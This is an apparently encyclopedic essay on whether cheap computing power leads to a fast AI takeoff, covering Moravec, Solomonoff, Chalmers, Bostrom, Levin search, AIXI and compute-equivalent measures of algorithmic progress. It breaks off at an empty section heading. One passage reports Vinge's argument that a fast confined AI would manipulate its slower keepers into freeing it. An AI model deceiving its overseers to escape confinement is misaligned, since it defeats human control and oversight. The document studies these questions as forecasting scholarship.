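# Computing power and algorithms in arguments for a fast AI takeoff

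## The hardware argument and its missing premise

The hardware argument is a family of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) that start from the falling price of computation. Computers grow cheaper and faster at a fairly steady rate, so at some date an affordable machine will perform as much calculation as a human brain. Machines as intelligent as people should arrive soon after that date, and machines far more intelligent than people soon after those. Engineers and futurists have made such forecasts since the 1970s. The first step extrapolates from recorded prices. Most of the dispute is about the second step, from hardware to intelligence, which depends on programs that nobody had written when the forecasts appeared.

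### Terms

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication, and engineers measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Developers of a program that reads handwritten digits on envelopes, for example, use compute in three ways. Training compute is used to produce the program by showing it thousands of labelled digits and adjusting it after each mistake. Inference compute is used to run the finished program on each new envelope. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, for instance by training twenty small versions to see which design makes the fewest errors.

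An algorithm, such as long division, is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. A learning algorithm turns data and compute into a capable system. In the example, it is the rule for adjusting the digit reader after a mistake. The product is a trained model, here the digit reader itself, which the post office can copy onto a thousand machines without training it again. Given recordings instead of digits, the same learning algorithm might produce a speech recogniser. People often call both the learning algorithm and the trained model "the algorithm", which makes arguments about AI progress hard to follow.

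Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast here if it takes months or less, as when a system matches an ordinary scientist in January and outperforms the whole profession by June. If it takes twenty years, it is slow. An intelligence explosion is AI progress that speeds itself up because AI improves AI. For example, one system designs a better learning algorithm, and the successor trained with it designs the next one sooner. The idea goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, which the philosopher David Chalmers quotes at the start of *The Singularity* (2010). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would also design better machines than people can. Chalmers describes the far end of this process, superintelligence, as AI at least as far beyond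 the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

### The argument and its authors

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, who both write on the long-term future of AI, reconstructed the hardware argument in a conference talk in Munich in October 2010. The summary in Sandberg (2010), *Why early singularities are softer*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Moore's law, the long exponential fall in the price of computing, will lead to cheap processors of human-brain level by, say, 2040.
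2. Once such processors are cheap, AI of human level will follow in at most 30 years.
3. That AI will then set off an intelligence explosion.

The argument therefore concludes that an intelligence explosion will occur by 2070. The abstract of the conference paper, Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, gives a slightly different version, in which the software probably follows within two decades of the hardware and human-level AI arrives before 2060. The interval changes from thirty years to twenty between two statements of the same argument, which suggests that little constrains it.

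The argument of the roboticist Hans Moravec fits the reconstruction best. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves about as quickly as the computers available to its researchers do. He put the brain at about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. His evidence for the link between speed and intelligence was historical. From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but AI progressed poorly, and the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because AI laboratories bought ever cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to individual AI programs doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country.

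Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of induction, fits less well. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did extrapolate hardware prices, and he built a small model of what happens once human-level machines exist. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, machines included, with the human community counted as 1; let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on AI machines. Then

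d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The machines bought each year add to the community, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the community's size. Solomonoff set the constant *A* so that human researchers alone would double *x* every four years. Under these equations, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. That time is about 11 years if each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price. Solomonoff inferred that the equations fail near that point and claimed only a growth factor of at least 100.

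Every quantity in the model is money, hardware or headcount. It assumes that buying another machine adds another researcher, which is true only if somebody already has a program that can do a researcher's work. Solomonoff recognized this and required that a general theory of problem solving, covering learning and the invention of new concepts, come first. He wrote that this milestone "seems to be the most critical bottleneck" and thought it might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whom Shulman and Sandberg also name, similarly wrote in *Technological Singularity* that writing the software is likely to be "a tricky process", full of false starts.

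### The step from processors to programs

So the argument depends mainly on the second premise, that cheap brain-level processors lead to human-level AI within a few decades. The premise gives a timeframe but doesn't explain how the AI would be developed. Someone has to find a learning algorithm or write the program by hand, and processor prices don't show how long that takes.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, noticed the missing premise early. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) had argued that computers were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and that this shortfall explained the field's disappointing progress. McCarthy (1976) replied in his *Comments* on the essay that current ideas might not yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He pointed out that, by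 Moravec's own figures, the computer they had could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, someone should already have been able to demonstrate a machine that could see, only very slowly, but nobody had. This test assumes that researchers already have the right program. If they are still looking for it, slow hardware holds them back, because they can't try hundreds of versions at two days each. McCarthy accepted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

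Later critics made the same point. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that someone must write the software that starts the process, and that "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) describes almost the reverse of Moore's law in software. Ten years earlier, Lanier's laptop had indexed its files in about an hour, but his new one took all night, even though it was far faster in every respect. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and many algorithms take much more than twice as long on a problem twice the size. He saw no sign that faster chips could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". His evidence comes mostly from ordinary software, such as operating systems and file search, and it shows that speed alone does not make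 programs better. It is weaker evidence about programs that learn. Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved, and speech recognition was one of Moravec's main examples.

Chalmers objected that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware". In his view, people have to find the right algorithms, and in 2010 no one had come close. He therefore rejected hardware extrapolation as a way to predict when AI would arrive, and cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as a fellow sceptic about both the role of hardware trends and forecasts on the scale of decades. Sandberg also lists Hofstadter, Lanier and Chalmers among the critics of the second premise. Unlike Lanier, Chalmers takes the intelligence explosion seriously and thinks the arguments for it are worth defending, but he wants them not to depend on hardware trends. Muehlhauser and Salamon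 (2012), who expect an explosion, also expressly decline to assume that hardware trajectories determine software progress.

### What cheap hardware does for the search

Defenders of the hardware argument can reasonably reply that computing power helps people find the software. Moravec's 1976 essay argues this by analogy with flight. A designer with a weak engine must get the aerodynamics nearly perfect before the aircraft will leave the ground, but a strong engine can lift even a poor design, and the designer learns from flying it. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote. Similarly, more processing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment instead of arguing from first principles. In a retrospective, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) called the growing computer "a platform to evolve the algorithms".

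Moravec's history of reading machines is better evidence than the analogy. At the end of the 1980s, good programs for reading printed text ran on computers of about 10 MIPS and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs of the late 1990s learned everything from examples. Speech recognition changed in the same way. The Sphinx II system at Carnegie Mellon drew its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Faster hardware made a different kind of algorithm practical, one that needs less human insight per task and more data and compute. Someone still had to devise the learning procedure, but a procedure may be worth devising for a 100 MIPS computer even if it would be hopeless on a 1 MIPS one.

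In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson noted that Moravec's examples (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because raw speed limited them. Those researchers had picked problems where they thought the limit was how much the program knew, and success in the first group is weak evidence about the second. Hanson also asked whether, if computer power drives progress, one should fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

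Moravec addressed the question with an example. Suppose 1,000 researchers with standard machines reach human-level AI in year 20, when the standard machine becomes powerful enough. If half are fired and the rest get twice the computing power, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the discoveries by then, because "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This was a large concession, because it meant that the number of trials limits progress alongside the power of the machines. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for the rate of successful trials, given both the researchers and their computers. Moravec had no such formula, but he still held that under the conditions of 1998 computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

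The inventor Ray Kurzweil, replying to Lanier in *One Half an Argument*, agreed that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. At those rates, programmers would become four times as productive over twelve years, while the price-performance of processors would improve about four-thousandfold.

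Shulman and Sandberg spent a sizeable part of their talk on the evidence that hardware improves AI, and Sandberg reports that in many domains they found the link "pretty weak, but not non-existent". Better hardware had brought striking gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, made larger datasets usable, and drawn more clever people into computer science. But software improvements often seemed to bring bigger gains. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They suspected a bottleneck that parallel work cannot remove, since 10,000 people working for one year probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten. From this they drew a conclusion about how sudden an early or a late takeoff would be.

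The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it describes computers in general. If Moravec's history is right, hardly any of that growth reached AI programs before 1990. Intelligence also has no unit of measurement, so there is no way to say that AI improved less than a billionfold. The evidence still supports the more modest finding that hardware and software both contributed, in proportions that differed between fields.

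### Four claims in one

"Brain-level hardware will soon bring superintelligence" merges four claims, which can fail separately.

1. Suitable algorithms exist. Some procedure, on some machine that people could build, produces human-level intelligence. Chalmers defends this from the brain: if the brain is a machine, another machine can in principle emulate it. McCarthy and Moravec agreed on this much while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

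2. People will find them soon. Existence sets no date. Solomonoff allowed up to 50 years for the theory alone. Chalmers in 2010 said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, yet thought it more likely than not before 2100.

3. They will run on the hardware available. McCarthy thought the computers of 1976 might be enough for a well-written program; Moravec wanted a million times more. It also matters which use of compute one has in mind. A brain-level processor is, by definition, large enough to do a brain's work, which is inference. Moravec expected factories to train robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the robot's own computer, and then to copy the result. A machine big enough to run the trained model may therefore be far too small to produce it, and the experiments that lead to the learning algorithm need compute of their own.

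4. They can then be improved quickly. Solomonoff's equations deliver acceleration through cheaper hardware alone, with the program left as it was. Lanier doubted that software could change both fast and far: germs adapt to a new drug within years, but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. And a research group that reached human-level AI through one lucky insight might have no second insight waiting, in which case its machines would join the search at about the level of the people already engaged in it.

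## What running a program faster changes

A computer that runs a thousand times faster gives the same answers in a thousandth of the time, as long as the program stays the same. In practice, the program rarely stays the same. Moravec's reading machines improved because researchers with faster computers also wrote different software for them, so his history cannot separate the effect of faster hardware from the effect of different software. To isolate the effect of speed, we can imagine running one unchanged program a million times faster and ask what it could do that it could not do before. The answer is very different for a mind, a chess program, and a program that tries out all other programs.

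### A fast dog and a fast human

In 1993, Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superhuman AI confined, even if it differed from a human mind only in speed. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called a very fast mind of human quality weakly superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity would require more than a higher clock speed, and gave the example of a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million-fold speed-up, the thousand years would pass in under nine hours, but few readers would expect them to produce much insight. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, though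 that would change the program itself.

He complained that much speculation about superintelligence imagines only the weak kind, but his own best analogy for the coming change partly relies on that kind too. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that run such trials much faster would open an equally large gap. But people overtook natural selection by using a different procedure, which can reject a bad idea before anyone dies of it, and not by running natural selection faster. The analogy therefore gives little support to the view that speed alone would open a gap of that size.

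In October 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put nearly the same question to a futurist mailing list. *Genius dogs* (Bostrom 1997) asked whether a human brain would be a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. Bostrom thought that both could be made to perform like one by carrying out the steps of a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and a universal one can run any program that an ordinary computer can run. A patient person with enough scrap paper can follow such a table by hand. Bostrom suggested that twenty poodles could do it too, if they were trained to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw. Their brains would then be copied onto an enormous computer, and a majority vote would keep a bored dog's mistakes from affecting the result.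 With the right program on the tape, the simulated dogs would together perform feats of genius.

Those who replied objected that the dogs contribute nothing. Yudkowsky (1997), who later became known for his writing on AI risk, answered that the program is the intelligent thing, whoever carries out its steps. The programmer Hal Finney (1997) pointed out that Bostrom had assumed a superintelligent program from the start. Finney was more interested in how hard such a program would be to create. He asked about a person who thinks a million times faster but has only his own powers of reasoning. He believed that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long he worked. As a test, he proposed giving an average man unlimited time on the hardest puzzles set by Mensa, the high-IQ society. Even a careful version of this test would cover only weeks of thought,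 while the claim is about millennia.

Speed can improve the quality of answers as well as their number. Anyone who works to a deadline and can tell a good answer from a bad one can use extra attempts to find a better answer. A chess player with an hour to think plays better moves than the same player with a minute. Sandberg (1997) overlooks this in separating qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time, and holding that speed raises only the second. His claim does seem right for his example of an uploaded dog, which "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia".

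Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) later gave these ideas the names that most writers now use. It distinguishes three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares this to the difference between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. The forms differ in direct reach, which is the range of tasks each can do as it stands. Bostrom holds that their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could in time build the others.

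The claim about indirect reach, applied to a fast human mind, is the strongest reason to think that speed might be enough. Unlike a dog, a person can keep notes, build instruments, invent a notation and program a computer, and each of these extends what the same brain can do. The people who discovered quantum mechanics probably had much the same brains as people of ten thousand years earlier, so the same kind of mind got from stone tools to atomic physics by accumulating work. At a million-fold speed-up, one person would have about 2,700 years of thinking time per day. The physicist David Deutsch goes further. He claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that artificial general intelligence and humans have the same range. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, disputed the part of the argument about the memory and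 speed of human brains.

However, a person can carry out the steps of a method without understanding it. A contributor to *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that at kindergarten age he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, from which one can build any computation, but that he would have had no idea why he was doing it and could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) that even an ant might come to understand human civilization if it had billions of years and enough notebooks to fill whole galaxies, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and someone would first have had to set the ant up to use them well. Universality guarantees that a person can execute a better mind's program, but it doesn't explain how the person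 would get that program.

The record of science supports the optimists less than it seems to, because it is the work of very many different people, while a single fast person brings one set of habits and blind spots to every problem. Returns also appear to diminish. In the discussion under the guide to Bostrom's chapter, one commenter reports that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, according to four lists of advances. That figure probably exaggerates the decline, since such lists may name about as many great discoveries for one period as for another, whatever the true rate. A commenter who works on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) gives a more concrete example. The first Nobel-winning measurements needed a flake, a few wires and a cold chamber. Within about a decade, a publishable experiment needed several flawless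 layers stacked without touching in the wrong places, a task that thinking faster does not speed up.

It seems likely that a fast human could eventually reach much of what a better mind could, at least where success is easy to recognize, and that a fast dog could not. Most of the difference comes from the human's ability to look for new methods. That search could still take a long time, depending on how rare good methods are, how the human looks for them, and what tools are available. If the fast human trains AI systems on an ordinary computer, for example, the human waits 2,700 years for a run that takes one calendar day.

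### Speed explosion and intelligence explosion

The same distinction applies to the feedback that is supposed to drive a takeoff. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence, and he separates two explosions accordingly. In a speed explosion, computers run the minds that design the next computers. Suppose that these designers double processor speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third six months, and

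2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In theory, the speed becomes infinite after four years, although it would reach physical limits first. Solomonoff's model is an early version of this argument. It differs from an intelligence explosion in that the designers never become more intelligent.

Machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or more intelligent without becoming faster. Chalmers combines the two by supposing that each generation takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After three generations and three and a half years, the machines are eight times as fast and a third more intelligent. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the four-year limit, they are a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. Without the gain in speed, every generation would take two calendar years, and intelligence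 would take more than fourteen years to double. The doubling of speed makes the intelligence explosion much faster, but it doesn't produce the 10% gain in intelligence at each generation. In his main argument, Chalmers likewise uses speed only to support the claim that superintelligence will come *soon* after AI passes the human level, and he argues on other grounds that it will come at all.

The four-year limit also requires every step in the design cycle to speed up along with the designers. If a factory needs three calendar months to make each new generation of chips, ten generations take about six and a half years instead of four. More importantly, the total time no longer approaches a limit as generations are added. Speed ends up doubling about every three months, which is fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

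In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter considered a society of simulated people inside a simulated world. If the computer speeds up the people and their world by the same factor, the inhabitants notice nothing, because every clock they can see has sped up too. Only an outside observer sees a change. Speed gives a mind an advantage only over something that has not sped up, such as a rival, a deadline or the physical world.

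Brain emulation, the simulation of a particular human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, is the clearest real candidate for gaining speed without better algorithms. Chalmers calls a method of producing AI extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He doubts that emulation qualifies, because beyond a certain point greater accuracy only produces a closer copy of the same person. Emulated researchers on fast hardware might still find an extendible method much sooner than ordinary researchers, and he expects them to help greatly. Speed would then contribute indirectly, and how much it helped would depend on the search for that method.

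### Looking further ahead

For one kind of search the value of speed is easy to calculate. Suppose that a program has to choose a sequence of steps, that each step offers *b* options, and that the program examines every possible sequence of *d* steps. There are *b*^*d* of them. A machine that is *S* times faster examines *S* times as many in the same period, so it can look *x* steps further, where

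*b*^(*d*+*x*) = *S* × *b*^*d*, and therefore *x* = log *S* / log *b*.

The existing depth *d* drops out. Multiplying the speed only adds a fixed number of steps, however deep the search already goes.

In chess a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. With *b* = 35, a million-fold speed-up lets a program look 3.9 half-moves further ahead, where a half-move is one turn by one player. A program that examines 1.5 million sequences per second can look four half-moves ahead in a second. To look eight half-moves ahead it needs more than 17 days, while a machine a million times faster needs about a second and a half. A whole game often lasts 80 half-moves or more.

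A better algorithm can increase the search depth gained from a given speed-up. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining a second move. If the first reply it considers wins the program's queen, the second move is already worse than the first, and the program can skip the other 34 replies. Pruning works best when the program examines the strongest moves first. In the ideal case, it examines about 2 × *b*^(*d*/2) sequences instead of *b*^*d* and still chooses an equally good move. Each speed-up then adds twice as many half-moves as it would without pruning.

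| Speed-up | Two options per step | Chess, every sequence | Chess, ideal pruning | Go (about 250 options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand-fold | 10.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Million-fold | 19.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Billion-fold | 29.9 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 3.8 |

At a depth of eight half-moves, ideal pruning cuts 2.25 trillion sequences to about 3 million, so the algorithm is equivalent to a 750,000-fold speed-up. At sixteen half-moves, it is equivalent to a speed-up of about a trillion, so no single speed-up of the old program matches the new one at every depth. Real programs don't order moves ideally, and their measured gains come from several improvements together.

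Several writers have argued from arithmetic of this kind that a takeoff is impossible. Gwern responds to one of them, the technologist Ramez Naam, who points to computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but chemistry is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need work proportional to *N*², where *N* is the size of the problem. Naam suggests that designing minds may be similar. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level.

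Gwern finds this model hard to make sense of, since the AI could produce a successor at 100% of its own level by copying itself. The argument also holds the supply of computation fixed, though a capable AI would presumably acquire more. In any case, *N*² is a mild obstacle compared with exhaustive search in chess, although both are non-linear. A million-fold speed-up allows a problem a thousand times larger under *N*², but only four more half-moves of chess search.

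His broader reply is that complexity theory describes how the work grows as problems become very large, usually for exact answers in the worst case. Practical problems are often easier. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Trying every route is infeasible for even a few dozen cities, but researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible for a world tour of 1,904,711. Small advantages can also matter a great deal. By Gwern's figures from 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at about 2882. That gap predicts that Komodo would score 94% in single games and, if the score is treated as a chance of winning, win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

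Gwern's replies defeat the claim that complexity theory keeps AI close to the human level, but they support an argument from hardware much less. Most of his ways around a hard problem are changes of algorithm: accept an approximate answer, use randomness, specialize to the cases that actually occur, or redefine the problem. A faster processor running the exhaustive program would not have found the world tour. Some of his other points do depend on speed, since a program that is ten times faster than a competitor's may win a customer or a stock trade, but these are gains on tasks that both programs can already do.

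### Trying every program

People who look for algorithms don't have to search as blindly as the exhaustive chess program, but with enough speed even blind search could in theory achieve nearly everything. In the 1997 discussion, Bostrom (1997) hypothesized that less than a week of teaching would enable a person of normal intelligence, who knows some basic programming, to program a superintelligence on an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. He suspected that the necessary algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and that a clever person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. He thought nobody had found it because it would be so inefficient as to be "practically useless". Another member of the list, writing as The Low Golden Willow (1997), replied that we already have such an algorithm: try many things, keep what works best, and repeat.

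Finney was doubtful. A year earlier he had asked the list to imagine a computer that finishes every program instantly, and had asked how long a typical programmer would need to make it intelligent. The few who answered thought that it might take days. Finney (1997) could not say what the first program should be. Even instant computation is of little use to a programmer who has no test for success. One could run Tierra, a simulation in which small programs reproduce and compete, until it produced something complex, but Finney expected a tangle that would take years to study and might contain intelligent beings that nobody could recognize.

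Where a test exists, the mathematician Leonid Levin had already described a universal method in 1973. Levin search applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, where one multiplication confirms the answer. It works as follows:

1. List all programs in order of length, measured in bits.
2. Run them side by side, and give a program of length *L* a share of about 2^(−*L*) of the computing time. A program that is one bit longer gets half as much.
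3. Check every output, and stop when one of them solves the problem.

If some program of length *L* solves the problem in *T* steps, including checking the answer, Levin search finds a solution within about 2^*L* × *T* steps. For a given program, the factor 2^*L* stays the same however large the problem gets. So if there is a fast, undiscovered way to factor numbers, Levin search already uses it, slowed by a constant factor. Theorists usually ignore constant factors when they compare running times, so by their measure Levin search is as good as any possible algorithm.

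The constant makes Levin search impractical. A million is about 2^20, so a million-fold speed-up reaches solution programs about 20 bits longer if *T* stays the same. A program of 100 bytes, roughly one long line of code, has 800 bits. A computer that can now find 40-bit solutions would need about 38 successive speed-ups of a million times each to reach 800 bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since it began. That is about 2^399, enough for Levin search to reach programs of about 50 bytes.

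The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language can speed up the search. If the language has a built-in command for something that would otherwise take 100 bits to write, every solution that uses it once becomes nearly 100 bits shorter, and the search becomes up to 2^100 times faster. No foreseeable hardware offers a similar speedup. But such a command encodes knowledge about which programs are likely to be useful, and someone has to supply that knowledge. Levin search also can't make use of a near miss, since a program either passes the check or fails it. Methods that build on partial success can do far better. The learning algorithms behind present AI systems, for example, adjust a model a little after each error. The calculation therefore shows only that speeding up an unguided search hardly helps to find good learning algorithms, which may not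 be hard to find by other methods.

Hutter extended the idea from problems with checkable answers to an agent acting in an unknown world. He called the result AIXI and published it in 2000. At each step the agent chooses an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. AIXI considers every program *q* that might be generating its world, discards those that conflict with what it has seen, and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−*L*(*q*)), where *L*(*q*) is the program's length. Shorter explanations count for more. It then chooses the action that leads to the most reward on the weighted average, assuming that it will also choose well later. With *m* as the last step to plan for and *U* as a universal computer, the action at step *k* is

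*a*ₖ = arg max over *a*ₖ of Σ over *o*ₖ*r*ₖ … max over *a*ₘ of Σ over *o*ₘ*r*ₘ of (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ 2^(−*L*(*q*)),

where the last sum covers every *q* for which *U*, given *q* and the actions, outputs exactly those observations and rewards. The alternating sums and maxima are an exhaustive search like the one in chess, with every computable world in place of the rules of the game.

The definition fits on an envelope, much as Bostrom had guessed three years before, but no computer can run it. The weights depend on which programs ever produce the required output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in general whether another program will ever stop. Bostrom (1997) had noticed the same difficulty in Finney's instantaneous computer, which could decide this because any program still running after one second would run forever. He suspected that the machine might be logically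 inconsistent. It is consistent if it is not an ordinary computer itself and is asked only about programs for ordinary computers.

Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, limits programs to *l* bits in length and *t* steps of running time per decision. The algorithm first searches for programs that choose actions, estimate future reward, and provably never overestimate it. Before every action, it runs all of these programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. In Hutter's sense, it performs at least as well as any program that meets the same limits and has such a proof. AIXItl is computable, but each decision takes on the order of 2^*l* × *t* steps, after the initial search for proofs. With a limit of 800 bits, 2^*l* is about 10^241.

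AIXI and AIXItl are relevant to the first of the four claims in the hardware argument, that suitable algorithms exist. With unlimited computation, a very short algorithm would be enough, or nearly so. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of the universal computer *U* can bias AIXI so strongly that it never explores and behaves badly permanently. These results don't support the claim that such algorithms will run on available hardware. A million-fold improvement, though enormous in engineering, is negligible next to 2^800, so a faster physical computer is hardly any closer to one on which AIXItl would be useful. Replacing insight with compute in practice would require an algorithm whose computing requirements grow far more slowly, and neither AIXI nor AIXItl is such an algorithm.

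### No free lunch

Some critics use a theorem to argue that no general learning algorithm can exist. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It covers search algorithms that examine one input at a time and never repeat one, and every function that assigns each input in a finite set a value from another finite set. Averaged over all these functions with equal weight, any two such algorithms have the same probability of finding any given sequence of values after any given number of examinations. They therefore perform equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the values found. For example, an algorithm that looks for the highest value is, on average, no better at finding it than one that looks for the lowest.

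Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning the year before. Suppose there are four inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and the learner has seen the labels of three. Two functions fit those labels, one that gives the fourth input a 0 and one that gives it a 1. If both are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time. A faster computer would not help, because the three labels contain no information about the fourth. For the same reason, the search theorem is stated in terms of the number of examinations, not the time spent between them.

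The usual reply accepts the theorem but rejects giving every function equal weight. Nearly all functions in the average are noise. If it takes *n* bits to write out a function's full table of yes-or-no values, fewer than one function in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table, because there are too few short descriptions. But the data people care about have patterns. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and an object that falls today will fall tomorrow. A learner that prefers simple explanations, as AIXI does through its weights, performs worse than its rivals on some of the noise but better on data with such patterns. This kind of preference is called an inductive bias, and every learner that generalizes has one.

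There is some evidence that one inductive bias can work across many subjects. Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, found that neural networks designed for images could also compress tables of data from unrelated fields, and that language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones even before any training. A shared bias toward simplicity makes a widely useful learner possible, but two learners with that bias can still differ enormously in how much data and compute they need to reach a given skill.

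## Measuring what an algorithm is worth in computing power

A new learning algorithm's worth can be measured by how much less compute it needs than an old one to reach the same skill. Its compute-equivalent gain is the old algorithm's compute divided by the new one's. Suppose the old algorithm takes six hours to train a digit reader to a 1% error rate, and the new one takes two hours on the same machine. The gain is 3, so switching algorithms saves the developers as much time as switching to a machine three times as fast.

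More exactly, let the new algorithm train with compute *C*, and let *C*(old) be the compute with which the old algorithm reaches the same error. Then the gain is

*G*(*C*) = *C*(old) / *C*.

Most writers treat *G* as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function because it may vary with the computing budget. *G* may also be undefined if the old algorithm levels off before it reaches the new one's result.

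Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. A laboratory that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, using algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020, uses 10^25 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. This measure is convenient for forecasting because it combines two trends. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

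This arithmetic assumes that better algorithms and more hardware are interchangeable. A laboratory with the old algorithm and a hundred times the hardware should perform as well as one with the old hardware and an algorithm a hundred times as efficient. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the new algorithm's curve must then be the old curve shifted sideways by a constant distance.

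A small difference in slope is enough to break the assumption. Take two algorithms that make equally many errors at compute *C*. As compute grows, the old one's error falls in proportion to compute^(−0.05) and the new one's in proportion to compute^(−0.06). If the new algorithm uses *x* times *C*, the old one needs *y* times *C*, where

*y*^(−0.05) = *x*^(−0.06), so *y* = *x*^1.2 and the gain is *y*/*x* = *x*^0.2.

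| Compute used | Error of the new algorithm (100% at *C*) | Error of the old algorithm on the same compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C*/1,000 | 151% | 141% | 0.25 |
| *C* | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 million × *C* | 44% | 50% | 16 |
| 10 billion × *C* | 25% | 32% | 100 |

At a million times *C* the old algorithm needs about 16 times more compute than the new one, and at ten billion times *C* it needs 100 times more. The errors themselves differ much less, but error falls so slowly with compute that closing even a small gap takes much more of it. An algorithmic improvement like this one, whose gain changes with the amount of compute, is called scale-dependent. At a thousandth of *C* the new algorithm is worse than the old one, and a researcher with only a small computer would probably discard it.

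Pruning in chess search is scale-dependent too, since it is worth a larger speed-up the deeper the program looks.

### Solvers and chess programs

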